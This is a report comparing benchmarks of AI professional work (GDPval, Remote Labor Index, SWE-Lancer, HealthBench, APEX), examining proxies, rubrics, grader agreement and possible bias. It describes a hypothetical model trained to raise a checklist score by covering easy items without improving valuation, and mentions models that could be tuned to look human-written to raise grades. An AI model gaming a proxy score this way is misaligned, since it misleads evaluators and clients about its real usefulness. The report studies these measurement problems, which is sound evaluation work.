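# Professional-work benchmarks as ground truth for the usefulness of AI: GDPval, Remote Labor Index, SWE-Lancer, HealthBench and APEX compared

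## What a professional-work benchmark measures and what would count as ground truth

In AI research, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers, so that anyone can compare models. For years, most benchmarks for language models looked like school exams, with multiple-choice questions, mathematics problems and short programming puzzles. More recently, AI companies and research groups have published benchmarks with tasks from paid occupations. The model gets a request that a lawyer, consultant or video editor might get, along with any files, and produces the deliverable requested, such as a memo, spreadsheet, animation or code.

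A model's score on a professional-work benchmark depends partly on which tasks are included, what the model may see and use, what it has to hand over, and who judges the result. Changing any one of these can change the score while the model stays the same. This matters because people read the scores as evidence of usefulness. They may be right to infer that an employer can use a model that does well on a financial analyst's tasks, but that inference depends on how the benchmark was designed. GDPval, the Remote Labor Index, SWE-Lancer, HealthBench and APEX are all meant to test professional work, but their designs differ greatly on these points.

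### The gold measure and its proxies

All five scores are proxies for whether the person who needs the work can use it and would accept it or pay for it. This report calls that outcome the gold measure. It is different from GDPval's "gold subset", which is the 220 tasks that OpenAI released to the public, and from the Remote Labor Index's "gold-standard deliverable", which is the human freelancer's own work. Observing the gold measure takes a real client with a real need, and often time, since a client may pay for a spreadsheet and find an error in it months later.

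A proxy is an easier measurement used in place of the gold measure, and the two can disagree. An expert's opinion of a report is a proxy for what the client would do with it, and a model that imitates the expert is in turn a proxy for the expert. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) call the automated grader they released with *GDPval* a proxy. They do not consider it a full substitute for their human experts, who needed over an hour for each comparison.

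Benchmarks are proxies for AI's usefulness at work, which researchers also study directly through field experiments in workplaces. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) points out that a field experiment's results apply to the particular workers and workflows in it, and that applying them to another organisation takes separate evidence. A public benchmark lets people compare systems on the same tasks before anyone deploys them.

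A proxy can work well until somebody starts optimising for it. Suppose a firm wants a model that writes acquisition memos, and its gold measure is the share of memos that a partner can send to the client unchanged. Because partners' time is expensive, the firm scores the memos on a ten-item checklist instead. Eight items concern coverage, such as whether the memo lists the main risks and names comparable deals, and two concern the valuation. However, the partner will send a memo if and only if the valuation is right.

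At first the model covers five of the eight coverage items on average. It gets the valuation right in 30% of memos, which earns it both valuation items in those memos. Its checklist score is (5 + 0.3 × 2) / 10 = 56%. The developer then trains the model to raise that score. Because coverage is easier to learn than valuation, the model learns to cover all eight items but values companies no better than before. Its score rises to (8 + 0.3 × 2) / 10 = 86%, but the partner still sends only 30% of the memos.

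Selection alone can do the same damage. Suppose the firm has twenty candidate models that all get the valuation right about 30% of the time but differ in how thoroughly they list things. If it buys the top scorer, it gets the most thorough lister, which is about as likely as the others to get the valuation right. Checking the proxy beforehand might not have given much warning, because across an ordinary range of weak and strong models, the strong ones tend to cover more and also value better. That correlation is real, but it breaks down when selection or other pressure favors the part of the score that is easy to raise.

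*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports trying detailed checklists in preliminary evaluations and dropping them because a deliverable could satisfy the listed items and still fail professional standards, especially in design work. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with 30 yes-or-no criteria per case, eleven models met generic criteria, such as those on communication and disclaimers, 60.2% of the time, but met criteria about the clinical content of the case only 38.8% of the time. Still, only about 1% of the responses that reached the benchmark's threshold of ten criteria did so without any case-specific content. Neither paper trained a model to maximise a checklist score, which is when one would expect models to start scoring well without doing good work.

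### Four things to write down about a work benchmark

Hua and colleagues propose a one-page record that describes any benchmark of knowledge work in four fields. The *represented activity* is the kind of work a task stands for, such as design, analysis, inspection or record-keeping. It is broader than a single task but narrower than an occupation. The label matters because similar-looking tasks can belong to different jobs. Someone who compiles a table of figures from a stack of reports may be finishing an analysis or checking one during an audit, and the standard for a good table differs. The *tested setting* covers the materials, the tools, the model's role and the point in the workflow where the model starts. The *required work product* is what must exist at the end so that the next person can inspect it and carry on. The *evaluated result* is the part of that product that the graders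 or tests examine.

As an example, Hua and colleagues filled in the record for one public GDPval task. The prompt gives the model the role of a federal grant manager who must build a tool to assess the risk of grant applicants. The activity is design. The setting includes no reference documents, so the model has to find the federal regulation named in the prompt. The required product is the finished tool. For the evaluated result, experts compare the tool with a human professional's version, and a public 54-point checklist covers formatting, length, topics and citations.

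The prompt requires the tool to work for all types of applicant and to include a yes-or-no question on every topic, with an exception for conflicts of interest. The checklist has no item for the first requirement and omits the exception in the second. Hua and colleagues call this an *evaluation gap*, meaning that the task materials or the makers' claims about the benchmark state a requirement that nobody checks. In a working grants office, the tool would also need formal sign-off and a place in the archive, but OpenAI never claimed to test that, and an analyst can only infer it from how such offices run. This kind of unchecked requirement is a *scope boundary*. The makers can close a gap by adding a check or claiming less. A scope boundary needs no repair because the score still supports what the makers claimed, but the score can't support claims that go beyond the boundary. Hua and colleagues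 also found gaps in APEX-SWE, Mercor's software benchmark, where work with altered data could pass every test in 13 of the 25 public tasks of one type.

The rule is fair to the people who build benchmarks but less helpful to someone deciding whether to use a model. A team that claims very little will have very few gaps, and a risk tool that the office can't file is just as hard to use when filing is outside the benchmark's scope. Boundaries can therefore leave a benchmark as far from the gold measure as gaps can. Filling in the record also takes judgement. A second author coded twelve fields for three benchmarks without seeing the first set of answers, and agreed fully on seven and partly on five.

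The fourth field is validity theory, the part of educational measurement that deals with what scores mean. Samuel Messick, one of its main theorists, argued that validity depends on whether evidence supports a particular interpretation of the scores, and so is not a property of the test itself. The same score could be read as "experts like this model's grant tools as much as a professional's" or as "this model can do a grant manager's job", and the second reading needs far more evidence. Michael Kane described the reasoning from performance to conclusion as a chain of inferences that starts with scoring, each of which needs its own evidence. For work benchmarks, later inferences run from the sampled tasks to the rest of the occupation, and from a complete, precise prompt to an office where, as Patwardhan and colleagues concede about GDPval, working out what the task is takes effort in itself.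 Whether GDPval is valid therefore depends on what its scores are used as evidence of.

### Rubrics, judges and scaffolds

Researchers call the checklists above rubrics. A rubric lists the criteria for one task, often with points attached, and a grader marks each criterion as met or not met. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) compares the criteria to unit tests, the automatic checks that programmers write for their code. One of its published examples, an investment-banking task about the purchase of a distributor of heating and cooling supplies, has a rubric of ten numerical criteria. The first requires the deliverable to give investors' net annual return in one scenario as 29.79%, and accepts anything from 29.49% to 30.09%. Such a criterion can be applied by a person or by an automated judge, which is an AI model that grades deliverables. The judge typically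 receives the request, the deliverable and one criterion at a time, and marks that criterion as met or not met.

Inter-rater agreement is how often two independent graders give the same verdict on the same work. The raw percentage can mislead. Suppose two graders each fail 95% of deliverables, choosing independently and at random. They will agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time, even though neither has judged quality. HealthBench therefore reports a different statistic, macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for "met" and "not met" verdicts. The random graders would score 0.50. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written medical summaries, used the same statistic to check HealthBench's automated judge against 6,200 grades by physicians.

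A benchmark score describes a model together with its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, files, time and repeated attempts. Readers of leaderboards tend to forget the scaffold. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) tested the same models on APEX-Agents, one of Mercor's benchmarks, through several tool interfaces. In every comparison, models scored higher with access to a command-line shell than without it.

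### The five benchmarks side by side

OpenAI built GDPval, SWE-Lancer and HealthBench. The Remote Labor Index comes from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a data company. Mercor, which runs a marketplace for expert labour, makes the APEX family, of which two benchmarks are relevant here. In APEX-v1-extended, a model answers a prompt with source documents attached. APEX-Agents (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, *APEX-Agents*, 2026) is built around simulated projects full of files and applications. SWE-Lancer contains over 1,400 jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, according to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). In *Can AI Freelancers Compete?*, Noever and McKee (2025) give the range of prices for these jobs.

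| Benchmark | Source of tasks | Field | Human time, or size of the job | Who or what grades | What counts as success | Headline unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professionals wrote them from their own work | 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy | 7 hours on average | Experts in the same occupation, who see unlabelled work | Graders prefer the AI deliverable to the professional's, or call a tie | Win-or-tie rate |
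| Remote Labor Index | Past freelance projects, mostly from Upwork | Video, 3D modelling, graphic design, audio, architecture, games and more | 28.9 hours on average, median 11.5 | Trained evaluators, by majority of three | The work is at least as good as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it | Automation rate |
| SWE-Lancer | Upwork jobs with known payouts | Software engineering | Payouts from $50 to $32,000 | Software tests; for managerial tasks, the original manager's choice | The code passes the tests, or the model picks the same proposal as the manager | Dollars "earned" and share of tasks passed |
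| HealthBench | 5,000 conversations, largely model-generated | Health questions | One reply in a conversation | GPT-4.1, with rubrics by 262 physicians | No pass mark: good and bad points add up | Share of available points |
| APEX-v1-extended | Professionals wrote them from day-to-day work | Investment banking, consulting, law, primary care | 2.7 hours (estimate) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with expert rubrics | No pass mark: each criterion counts | Mean share of criteria met |
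| APEX-Agents | Professionals wrote them inside simulated projects | Investment banking, consulting, corporate law | 1.8 hours (estimate) | Gemini 3 Flash, with expert rubrics | The work meets every criterion | Pass@1, the chance that a single run succeeds |

The hours may be inaccurate, because freelancers reported their own for the Remote Labor Index and experts estimated them for APEX-Agents. When other experts did 96 of the APEX-Agents tasks from scratch, they took 1.37 hours on average, compared with an estimate of 1.70.

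The benchmarks also differ in how they present tasks. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, note that GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply only the information a task needs, while APEX-Agents leaves the model to find it among duplicate files and unrelated projects. In all three, the model works from a single prompt and cannot ask the client questions, which is a large omission for most jobs.

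How the benchmarks compare depends largely on who or what grades the work. An expert in the same occupation knows the craft but has no money at stake and no use for the deliverable. Brand and Burnham observe that little is known about what keeps such graders thinking like a paying customer rather than reacting to surface polish. Software tests are unaffected by polish, but they miss anything their writers did not think to test. An automated judge is cheap enough to run on everything, but someone has to check its grades.

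Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index judge the AI's work from the point of view of a "reasonable client", but no client receives it. SWE-Lancer's payouts were real money, but clients paid them to humans, and nobody has paid the model. GDPval's dollar values are even less direct, since Patwardhan and colleagues estimated them by multiplying estimated hours by the median wage for the occupation. In each case the price reflects how much the human's work was worth to someone, or roughly what it would have cost. It doesn't show whether the same client would have paid that sum for the model's version, which is the gold measure.

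Rubrics also differ in granularity, meaning how finely they divide quality into separate criteria. The Remote Labor Index has a single overall verdict, APEX-Agents averages about four criteria per task, HealthBench has a median of 11 per conversation, and APEX-v1-extended averages nearly 15. Bencheck and colleagues argue that short, self-contained statements are in principle easier to judge than a vague quality like helpfulness. That is plausible, but relying on such statements is also how the firm with the acquisition memos got into trouble. How the criteria are combined matters as much as how many there are. A deliverable that meets nine criteria out of ten scores 90% under APEX-v1-extended and zero under APEX-Agents. Which score is more accurate depends on whether the client needed the tenth criterion to be met.

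## Blind comparison by experts in the same occupation: GDPval

For GDPval's headline score, an expert reads a request, opens a professional's deliverable and a model's without being told which is which, and decides which is better. This is closer to how a client might look at the work than scoring it against a list of criteria, because the expert can react to anything in the file. How well the score indicates usefulness depends on which tasks OpenAI chose and what the experts respond to when they compare the files.

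### From the national accounts to 1,320 tasks

Patwardhan and colleagues chose GDPval's occupations by their weight in the US economy rather than by what models already did well. They kept the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of gross domestic product in the second quarter of 2024, including manufacturing, finance, health care and government. Within each sector they looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the largest total pay. They used GPT-4o to label each occupation's tasks, as listed in the US Department of Labor's O\*NET database, as digital or not. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its work, with each task weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations, which include lawyers, software developers, registered nurses, concierges and private detectives, together earn about $3 trillion a year.

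They then recruited people from these occupations to write the tasks. Applicants needed at least four years of experience, and those accepted had 14 on average. Each expert turned a piece of their own work into a task with two parts: a request, often with reference files, and a reference deliverable. In one task, shown on Patwardhan and colleagues' conference poster, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn notes and screenshots into a branded PDF that explains to colleagues how to enter reservations. OpenAI's models screened each task for faults, such as being too simple, and at least three people reviewed it. One reviewer came from the same occupation and checked that a colleague could do the task with the materials supplied.

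This produced 1,320 tasks, or 30 per occupation. OpenAI published five per occupation, 220 in all, and the paper's headline results come from these.

The commonly quoted average is seven hours of human work per task, but the times vary widely. Half of the public tasks took five hours or less, and the longest took 100 hours. The paper also gives two different means for the public tasks, 404 minutes (6.7 hours) in the cost analysis and 9.5 hours in the summary table. Each task's dollar value is its hours multiplied by the median wage, so any error in the hours carries over into the dollar value. By this method, the average public task is worth $398 and the median $175.

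Starting from the wage bill stops the makers from picking whatever suits their models, but it doesn't make the sample representative of each job. The public tasks cover 208 of the 1,470 O\*NET tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues counted, about 14%. GDPval also leaves out work that depends on unwritten knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or talking to other people. Such work takes up a large part of a nurse's or social worker's day.

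Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, object for a different reason to choosing tasks by share of GDP. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields that can use the best models profitably, such as chip design and quantitative trading. They were launching a rival benchmark that leaves out government and real estate. They may be right about the revenue, but measuring how much ordinary office work a model can do requires a sample that includes such work.

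### How the experts grade

The graders come from the task's occupation, see the reference files, may have to rank more than two deliverables at once, and write a justification. For the main results, each model attempted each of the 220 tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt. That makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. Each comparison takes over an hour, so scoring one model takes about a working year of expert time. Because of this, OpenAI also offers an automated grader, which a later section examines.

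To measure how much experts agree, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict 1 if the expert preferred the model's deliverable, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the expert preferred the human's. Agreement between two experts is one minus the difference between their scores, so a win and a tie count as half agreement. Agreement averaged 71%.

Two graders who tossed coins would agree 50% of the time, so the experts did better than chance, but not by a huge margin. The average also includes some easy cases, because graders agree more often by chance when most verdicts go the same way. If a model wins only one comparison in eight, chance agreement is 78%. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement on the weakest models, so agreement on some of the stronger ones was below the 71% average.

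Random disagreement between experts mostly averages out over 1,980 comparisons, but it can also pull scores toward 50%. If one deliverable in every pair really were better, and each expert picked the wrong one 18% of the time, two experts would agree in about 70% of cases, close to the observed figure. A model that always did better work than the human would then score only 82%, and one that always did worse work would score 18%. GPT-4o scored below 18%, so the error rate can't be the same for every pair. Experts presumably make fewer errors when the gap in quality is wide. Some disagreement also reflects different preferences rather than error, since two competent lawyers may want different memos, just as two clients may. So nobody knows what a perfect model would score. Brand and Burnham add that some of the human deliverables may leave little room for improvement, which would limit how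 often any model can win outright.

### What a win-or-tie rate means

A model exactly as good as the professionals would have a win-or-tie rate a little above 50%, because the rate counts ties as well as wins. If graders compared two equally good professionals and called 14% of the comparisons ties, each professional would win half of the remaining 86%, or 43%, for a win-or-tie rate of 57%. A rate of 50% is still often read as equality with professionals, and the conference poster draws its "parity line" there.

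The rate also only measures how a model's deliverable compares with the professional's, and a narrow loss counts the same as a disastrous one. A model can therefore win with work that a client would reject, if the professional's work is worse, or lose with work that the client would happily pay for, if the professional's is excellent.

In an appendix, Patwardhan and colleagues took deliverables by GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, that had lost to the human's, and asked other experts from the occupation how bad they were. The most common rating, at about 48%, was "acceptable but subpar", meaning that someone could use the work but the human's was stronger. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". The catastrophic ratings, about 3% of the total, cover failures such as insulting a customer, giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. In the remaining 23%, the new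 expert disagreed with the original verdict and thought the model's work was better.

The paper's cost analysis gives GPT-5 a win rate of 39%, so it lost about 61% of its comparisons. If the rated losses were typical, about 18% of all its deliverables were unfit for use, including nearly 2% that were catastrophic. The other 82%, about twice the win rate, were usable, provided that everything that won was usable too. A client who wants something adequate and cheap might therefore get more from GPT-5 than its win rate suggests. A hospital could reasonably refuse to use it, because about one deliverable in 55 would be catastrophic. Both conclusions are uncertain, because no expert rated the professionals' own work on the same scale, and professionals also make catastrophic mistakes.

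What a given rate is worth in working time depends on the cost of checking. Patwardhan and colleagues worked this out for an expert who tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the whole task if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H,

where M is the model's time, R is the expert's review time, w is the win rate and H is the time the expert needs to do the task alone. On average H was 404 minutes and R was 109 minutes. GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as the human, so M was about 4.5 minutes. With w at 39%, the total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The expert finishes 1.12 times as fast as without the model, which is a long way from 90 times. With GPT-4o the expert would have been slower than working alone.

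By the same formula, a model that won every time would make the expert only about 3.6 times as fast, because every deliverable would still need nearly two hours of review. The formula assumes that the expert starts again after a subpar draft, which understates the model's benefit because experts can often repair the draft instead. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out the consequences of catastrophic mistakes and assumed that the reviewer finds every error, both of which overstate the benefit.

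### Scores from 2025 to late 2026

GPT-4o, the earliest model in the series, won or tied 13.7% of its comparisons, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. GPT-5, released roughly a year later, reached 38.8%, as CoinGeek reported. Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, had the best score in the original study, at 47.6%. By February 2026, Brand and Burnham put the top score at 74%, for GPT-5.2 Pro. In the newest official results, from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), GPT-5.5 leads with a win-or-tie rate of 84.9%.

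| Published | Model | Wins or ties | Who graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | GPT-4o | 13.7% | Three experts per attempt |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 38.8% | Three experts per attempt |
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | Three experts per attempt |
| By February 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 71% | Experts, number not stated |
| By February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 74% | Experts, number not stated |
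| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | Not stated |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | Not stated |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | Not stated |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | Not stated |

The last column matters because OpenAI published the April figures without saying who graded them. Readers therefore can't tell whether the 84.9% is still based on nine long expert comparisons per task, or whether it is comparable with the 47.6%.

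The 84.9% is also the last absolute figure in the series. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which introduced the company's next generation of models in July, replaced the win-or-tie rate with ratings on GDPval-AA, an outside version of the benchmark in which a model does the judging. The launch tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, include no results from any version of GDPval. In November the company announced results on "GDPval v2", an internal successor with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points above its predecessor on this test, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), which does not give an absolute score or identify the graders. The gain is hard to use as evidence because the starting score is unknown and the test is unpublished.

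A gap of two or three points between models in the table could easily be luck. GPT-5.5 Pro, the version that OpenAI sells for harder questions, scored 82.3%, below the ordinary GPT-5.5. If OpenAI kept the original design of 1,980 comparisons, the standard error of such a score (the typical size of its chance variation) is between 0.8 and 2.4 points. The lower value assumes that the nine comparisons on a task are independent, and the higher one assumes that they all have the same result.

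The split between wins and ties can matter more than their total. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 74% (60% wins and 14% ties) and GPT-5.2 scored 71% (50% wins and 21% ties), so the models differ by three points in total but by ten points in wins.

Tasks can also become easier as time passes. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of the public tasks assume a date that has since passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier to write when the model can look up what happened. But even if newer models won all of these tasks and older models lost them all, the overall rate would rise by only about five points. The best score rose by 37 points between September 2025 and April 2026. Unless the grading changed a lot, most of that increase must have another cause.

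An average over 44 occupations also hides differences by task length and sector. In the original study, win rates were highest on tasks that took a human under two hours and declined steadily as tasks got longer. The strongest models nearly matched the experts in government, retail and wholesale trade, while in some other sectors every model did poorly.

### Are the experts grading the work or its appearance?

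A person comparing two documents may prefer the more polished one even if its content is no better. The original study has some evidence on this, although Patwardhan and colleagues didn't collect it for that purpose.

GDPval reports that many of GPT-5's failures were plain formatting errors and describes a long general prompt written to deal with them. Most of the prompt concerns appearance. It bans unusual characters and emojis, names safe fonts and has the model convert every page or slide to an image to look for cut-off or overlapping text. One step has the model summarise the request and check the deliverable against it. GDPval also improved the scaffold, for example by having GPT-5 choose the best of four attempts.

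With the prompt, GPT-5 looked at its own pages in 97% of runs, up from 15%. Black squares no longer appeared in its PDFs, over half of which had contained them before. The share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. Experts preferred GPT-5's work 5 percentage points more often.

The prompt contained nothing that could improve the model's knowledge of accounting or law, so the five-point gain does not reflect better professional judgement. The gain still matters, because nobody can send a client a report full of black squares, and checking a file before handing it over is part of the job. If experts mostly rewarded appearance, removing a glaring defect from half the PDFs should have produced a gain of more than five points, although nearly two thirds of the slide decks still looked bad. A cleaner test, which the study does not include, would give experts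 the same content in good and bad formatting, and then good formatting with wrong figures.

The comparison between Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 suggests more clearly that appearance affected the grades. Claude did especially well on layout and formatting, and GPT-5 on following instructions and calculating correctly, yet Claude finished almost nine points ahead. GPT-5 led on pure-text deliverables, where layout counts for less, and Claude led on every other file type. Patwardhan and colleagues warn that text tasks come from different occupations than slide or spreadsheet tasks, so layout may not explain the whole reversal. The two models also ran in different setups. OpenAI used Claude's consumer web app to get its file-creation feature, and ran its own models with web search and a code tool. Even so, the ranking would have misled someone choosing a model for calculations that must be right.

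A second weakness is that the comparisons may not have been fully blind. The researchers removed model names from the file names but did not change the writing, and the models had recognisable habits. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Recognising that work came from an AI matters more than recognising which model produced it, because every headline comparison is between a model and a human. An expert who recognises the AI's work might mark it down out of loyalty to the profession, or mark it up because they are impressed that an AI did so well.

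The study shows that bias was possible but contains no evidence of it in either direction. A simple check would have been to ask graders to guess which deliverable came from an AI, then compare the verdicts where they guessed right with those where they guessed wrong. Some of the clues are also real faults, since a client wouldn't want a report that names Grok as its author. Others, such as em dashes, do the client no harm. If experts do mark down work that they recognise as AI-written, a developer could raise the score by training a model to write more like a person, without improving the work.

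In the third experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues removed context from the prompts, shortening them to 42% of their original length on average. They cut details such as where to find data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and what format the deliverable should have. GPT-5's scores fell, and the researchers report that it struggled to work out the missing context. They used an earlier version of the public tasks, so the scores can't be compared with the headline results.

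This drop is the study's best evidence that experts judge more than appearance. A model can produce a good-looking document from a vague prompt, so if experts judged only appearance, removing the directions to the data should have made little difference. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the shorter prompts also left out the formatting instructions, which may explain part of the drop.

The experiment raises more concern about the tasks. A manager who has to write down where the figures are and which method to use has already done some of the work, and GDPval tests the model only on what remains. However, the experts who graded the tasks rated 89% of the prompts as well specified, meaning about as clear and detailed as they would expect in practice. The concern and the rating could both be right if colleagues who already share a lot of background write requests that look complete to each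 other. The researchers report scores on the shortened prompts only for GPT-5, so we don't know how much worse other professionals would do with the shorter prompts.

### What an expert can catch and a checklist can miss

OpenAI also publishes rubrics for the public tasks, so readers can compare the two ways of grading on a single case. The federal grant manager's risk-assessment tool is a good example because Hua and colleagues found that its rubric lacks an item on types of applicant and an exception for conflicts of interest.

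Suppose a model writes a tool for assessing grant applications, but its questions are about trustees and donations and suit only charities, not universities or city governments. The tool could still earn all its points for headings, length, topics and citations. An expert who has assessed grant applications would probably imagine using it on the next one and see that it doesn't work.

On conflicts of interest, a model that follows the prompt and leaves out the yes-or-no question may lose points under the rubric, while a model that carelessly includes it keeps them. An expert who has the prompt can judge both responses correctly.

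An expert comparing two deliverables could catch such problems but might not. Hua and colleagues examined the task materials, not the graders' verdicts, so nobody has shown that an expert noticed either problem. Experts who agree 71% of the time will sometimes overlook things. Comparison can also miss an error that a good rubric would catch. If the professional who wrote the reference deliverable also forgot the exception for conflicts of interest, both tools would share the fault, and the expert would have no reason to prefer either on that point. If the tools were otherwise equal, the verdict would be a tie, which counts in the model's favor.

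## Judging whether a client would accept the work: the Remote Labor Index

Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index (RLI) compare the AI's deliverable with a freelancer's and also decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the work they ordered. This sets a minimum standard that GDPval lacks. In GDPval, a model can win a comparison with work that no client would want, as long as the professional's work is worse. Unlike GDPval's tasks, most of RLI's are jobs that a client once paid for.

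### Old jobs, bought from freelancers

Mazeika and colleagues advertised on Upwork, hired freelancers in each eligible category and bought samples of their past work. The 358 freelancers had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the platform. They supplied 550 projects, at an average price of $41 each, and the researchers report that 207 remained after review. The researchers added 33 projects found online, with the creators' permission, and seven from freelancers they hired to cover unusual kinds of work. These add up to 247, but the final set has 240 projects, and the researchers do not explain the difference.

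Scale AI says it chose freelance work because each job is self-contained and comes with a clear brief, a price and a deliverable. An RLI project consists of the brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work, which serves as the reference deliverable. In one project, the client supplied pictures of a pair of earbuds and wanted a 3D model and five short product animations. In another, the client wanted an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for specified instruments. According to Brand and Burnham, the freelancers reported spending 60 hours on the earbuds project and 30 on the song.

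The average project took 28.9 hours and the median 11.5, because a few very long jobs, of up to 450 hours, raise the average. Prices are similarly skewed, with a mean of $633 and a median of $200. Some of the prices are freelancers' estimates of a fair price rather than sums a client paid, and hours are missing for 16% of the projects. Still, the self-reported hours and prices correlate well, which Brand and Burnham take as a sign that they are fairly realistic.

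The briefs are tidier than what a freelancer usually gets. Mazeika and colleagues kept the client's wording where they could, but they put every brief under the same three headings and asked freelancers for any missing information. The model therefore starts with some information that the original freelancer may have had to get from the client, and it is told not to ask questions.

### What the set leaves out

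The Remote Labor Index excludes work that requires talking to the client, working in a team, physical labour or access to the client's live systems. It also excludes work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. Deliverables must open in a web-based viewer, which rules out desktop software and back-end development. The index leaves out most legal work because of privacy concerns. The remaining work covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories.

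The viewer requirement shapes the set the most. Evaluators have to see or hear the result, and Brand and Burnham say this is why RLI leans toward video, images, 3D models and sound. Mazeika and colleagues defend the mix by arguing that real freelance work is much less concentrated in software and writing than earlier benchmarks were. However, they estimated the mix of real freelance work by classifying the names of Upwork's categories, so a category with a thousand jobs counts the same as one with ten. They acknowledge in their appendix that the jobs themselves lean more toward software.

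Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects, so including them would have provided little information. The exclusion makes sense for a benchmark meant to track progress, but it lowers the scores, which matters a great deal to anyone who reads them as the share of remote work that AI can do. The best agent at launch completed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. If the set had also contained 24 writing projects and the agent had completed 18 of them, its score would have been 24 out of 264, or 9%.

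### The reasonable client

An evaluator reads the brief, looks through the input files and the freelancer's work, and then examines the AI's deliverable. There are three possible ratings:

1. The AI's work does not satisfy the brief as well as the freelancer's, or is of significantly lower quality, so that a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
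3. The same as 2, and its overall quality is higher than the freelancer's.

The automation rate is the share of projects that a majority of three evaluators rate 2 or 3. Each evaluator also writes a justification. Evaluators are told to think as a reasonable client would and to set aside their own taste. Under the instructions' "zone of acceptable error", they should forgive a small flaw or minor omission in the AI's work if the freelancer's work has the same fault.

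The rating scale has no clear place for work that is worse than the freelancer's but still good enough. A plain but usable video that satisfies the brief less well than the freelancer's can't get a 2, but a 1 means that a reasonable client would reject it. Such cases could be common, since experts rated nearly half of GPT-5's losing deliverables in GDPval as acceptable but subpar. If evaluators mostly give this work a 1, the automation rate understates how much of the AI's output is usable.

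Evaluators also know which deliverable is the AI's, because the freelancer's work appears as the reference. Their training materials describe typical AI faults, such as nonsensical text in images. This knowledge helps evaluators find faults quickly, but it could make them stricter with the AI than a client who doesn't know where the work came from.

Evaluators spend 11.4 minutes on average on each judgment, with a suggested limit of 20. That is short for a project that took a freelancer days, and much less than the hour or more that GDPval's experts spend on a comparison. It was probably enough at launch, because many deliverables had glaring faults and evaluators could stop once they found one that made the work unusable. Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluations to take longer as the work improves.

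### The case against a rubric for each project

*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety's July 2026 update on RLI, describes a ring design project that illustrates why Mazeika and colleagues dropped the rubrics they had tried first. The client wanted an existing engagement ring redrawn with a marquise-cut stone instead of its emerald-cut one, and asked for a 3D model and photorealistic images in rose gold and yellow gold.

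A rubric based on this brief might have items for the shape of the stone, the two metals and the model file. A ring could meet all of them and still look amateurish. Anthropic's Fable 5 designed a much better ring than earlier models did, but the Center for AI Safety called the ring unprofessional because the prongs holding the stone were rounded and low-effort. A jeweller could have added an item about prongs, but would have had to foresee the fault. A vaguer item, such as "the setting looks professional", would require the same kind of overall judgment that the rubric was meant to replace.

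This is a good argument for design work, but a weaker one for projects such as data entry, where a list of correct values covers most of what the client wants. Mazeika and colleagues did not publish the results of their trials with rubrics, so it's unclear how often rubric scores differed from overall verdicts. Overall verdicts are also only reliable if evaluators agree on what a reasonable client would accept.

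### How much does 94.4% agreement show?

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators using the final version of the instructions agreed 94.4% of the time on the automation rate. The team had revised the instructions and audited the evaluators until agreement on a random subset of projects was at least 85%. The paper does not define the 94.4% figure, which might be the share of pairs of evaluators who gave the same verdict or the share of projects on which all three did. It also does not estimate how often evaluators would agree by chance.

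The paper does not include the following calculation, but chance agreement is easy to work out. If two evaluators each accept a share p of the deliverables, independently of each other, they agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of deliverables at random, matching the best score at launch, would agree 95.1% of the time, slightly more often than the 94.4% reported for the real evaluators. If the 94.4% means that all three evaluators agreed, the chance level is p³ + (1 − p)³, where p is the acceptance rate. That comes to 92.7%, only slightly lower than the reported figure.

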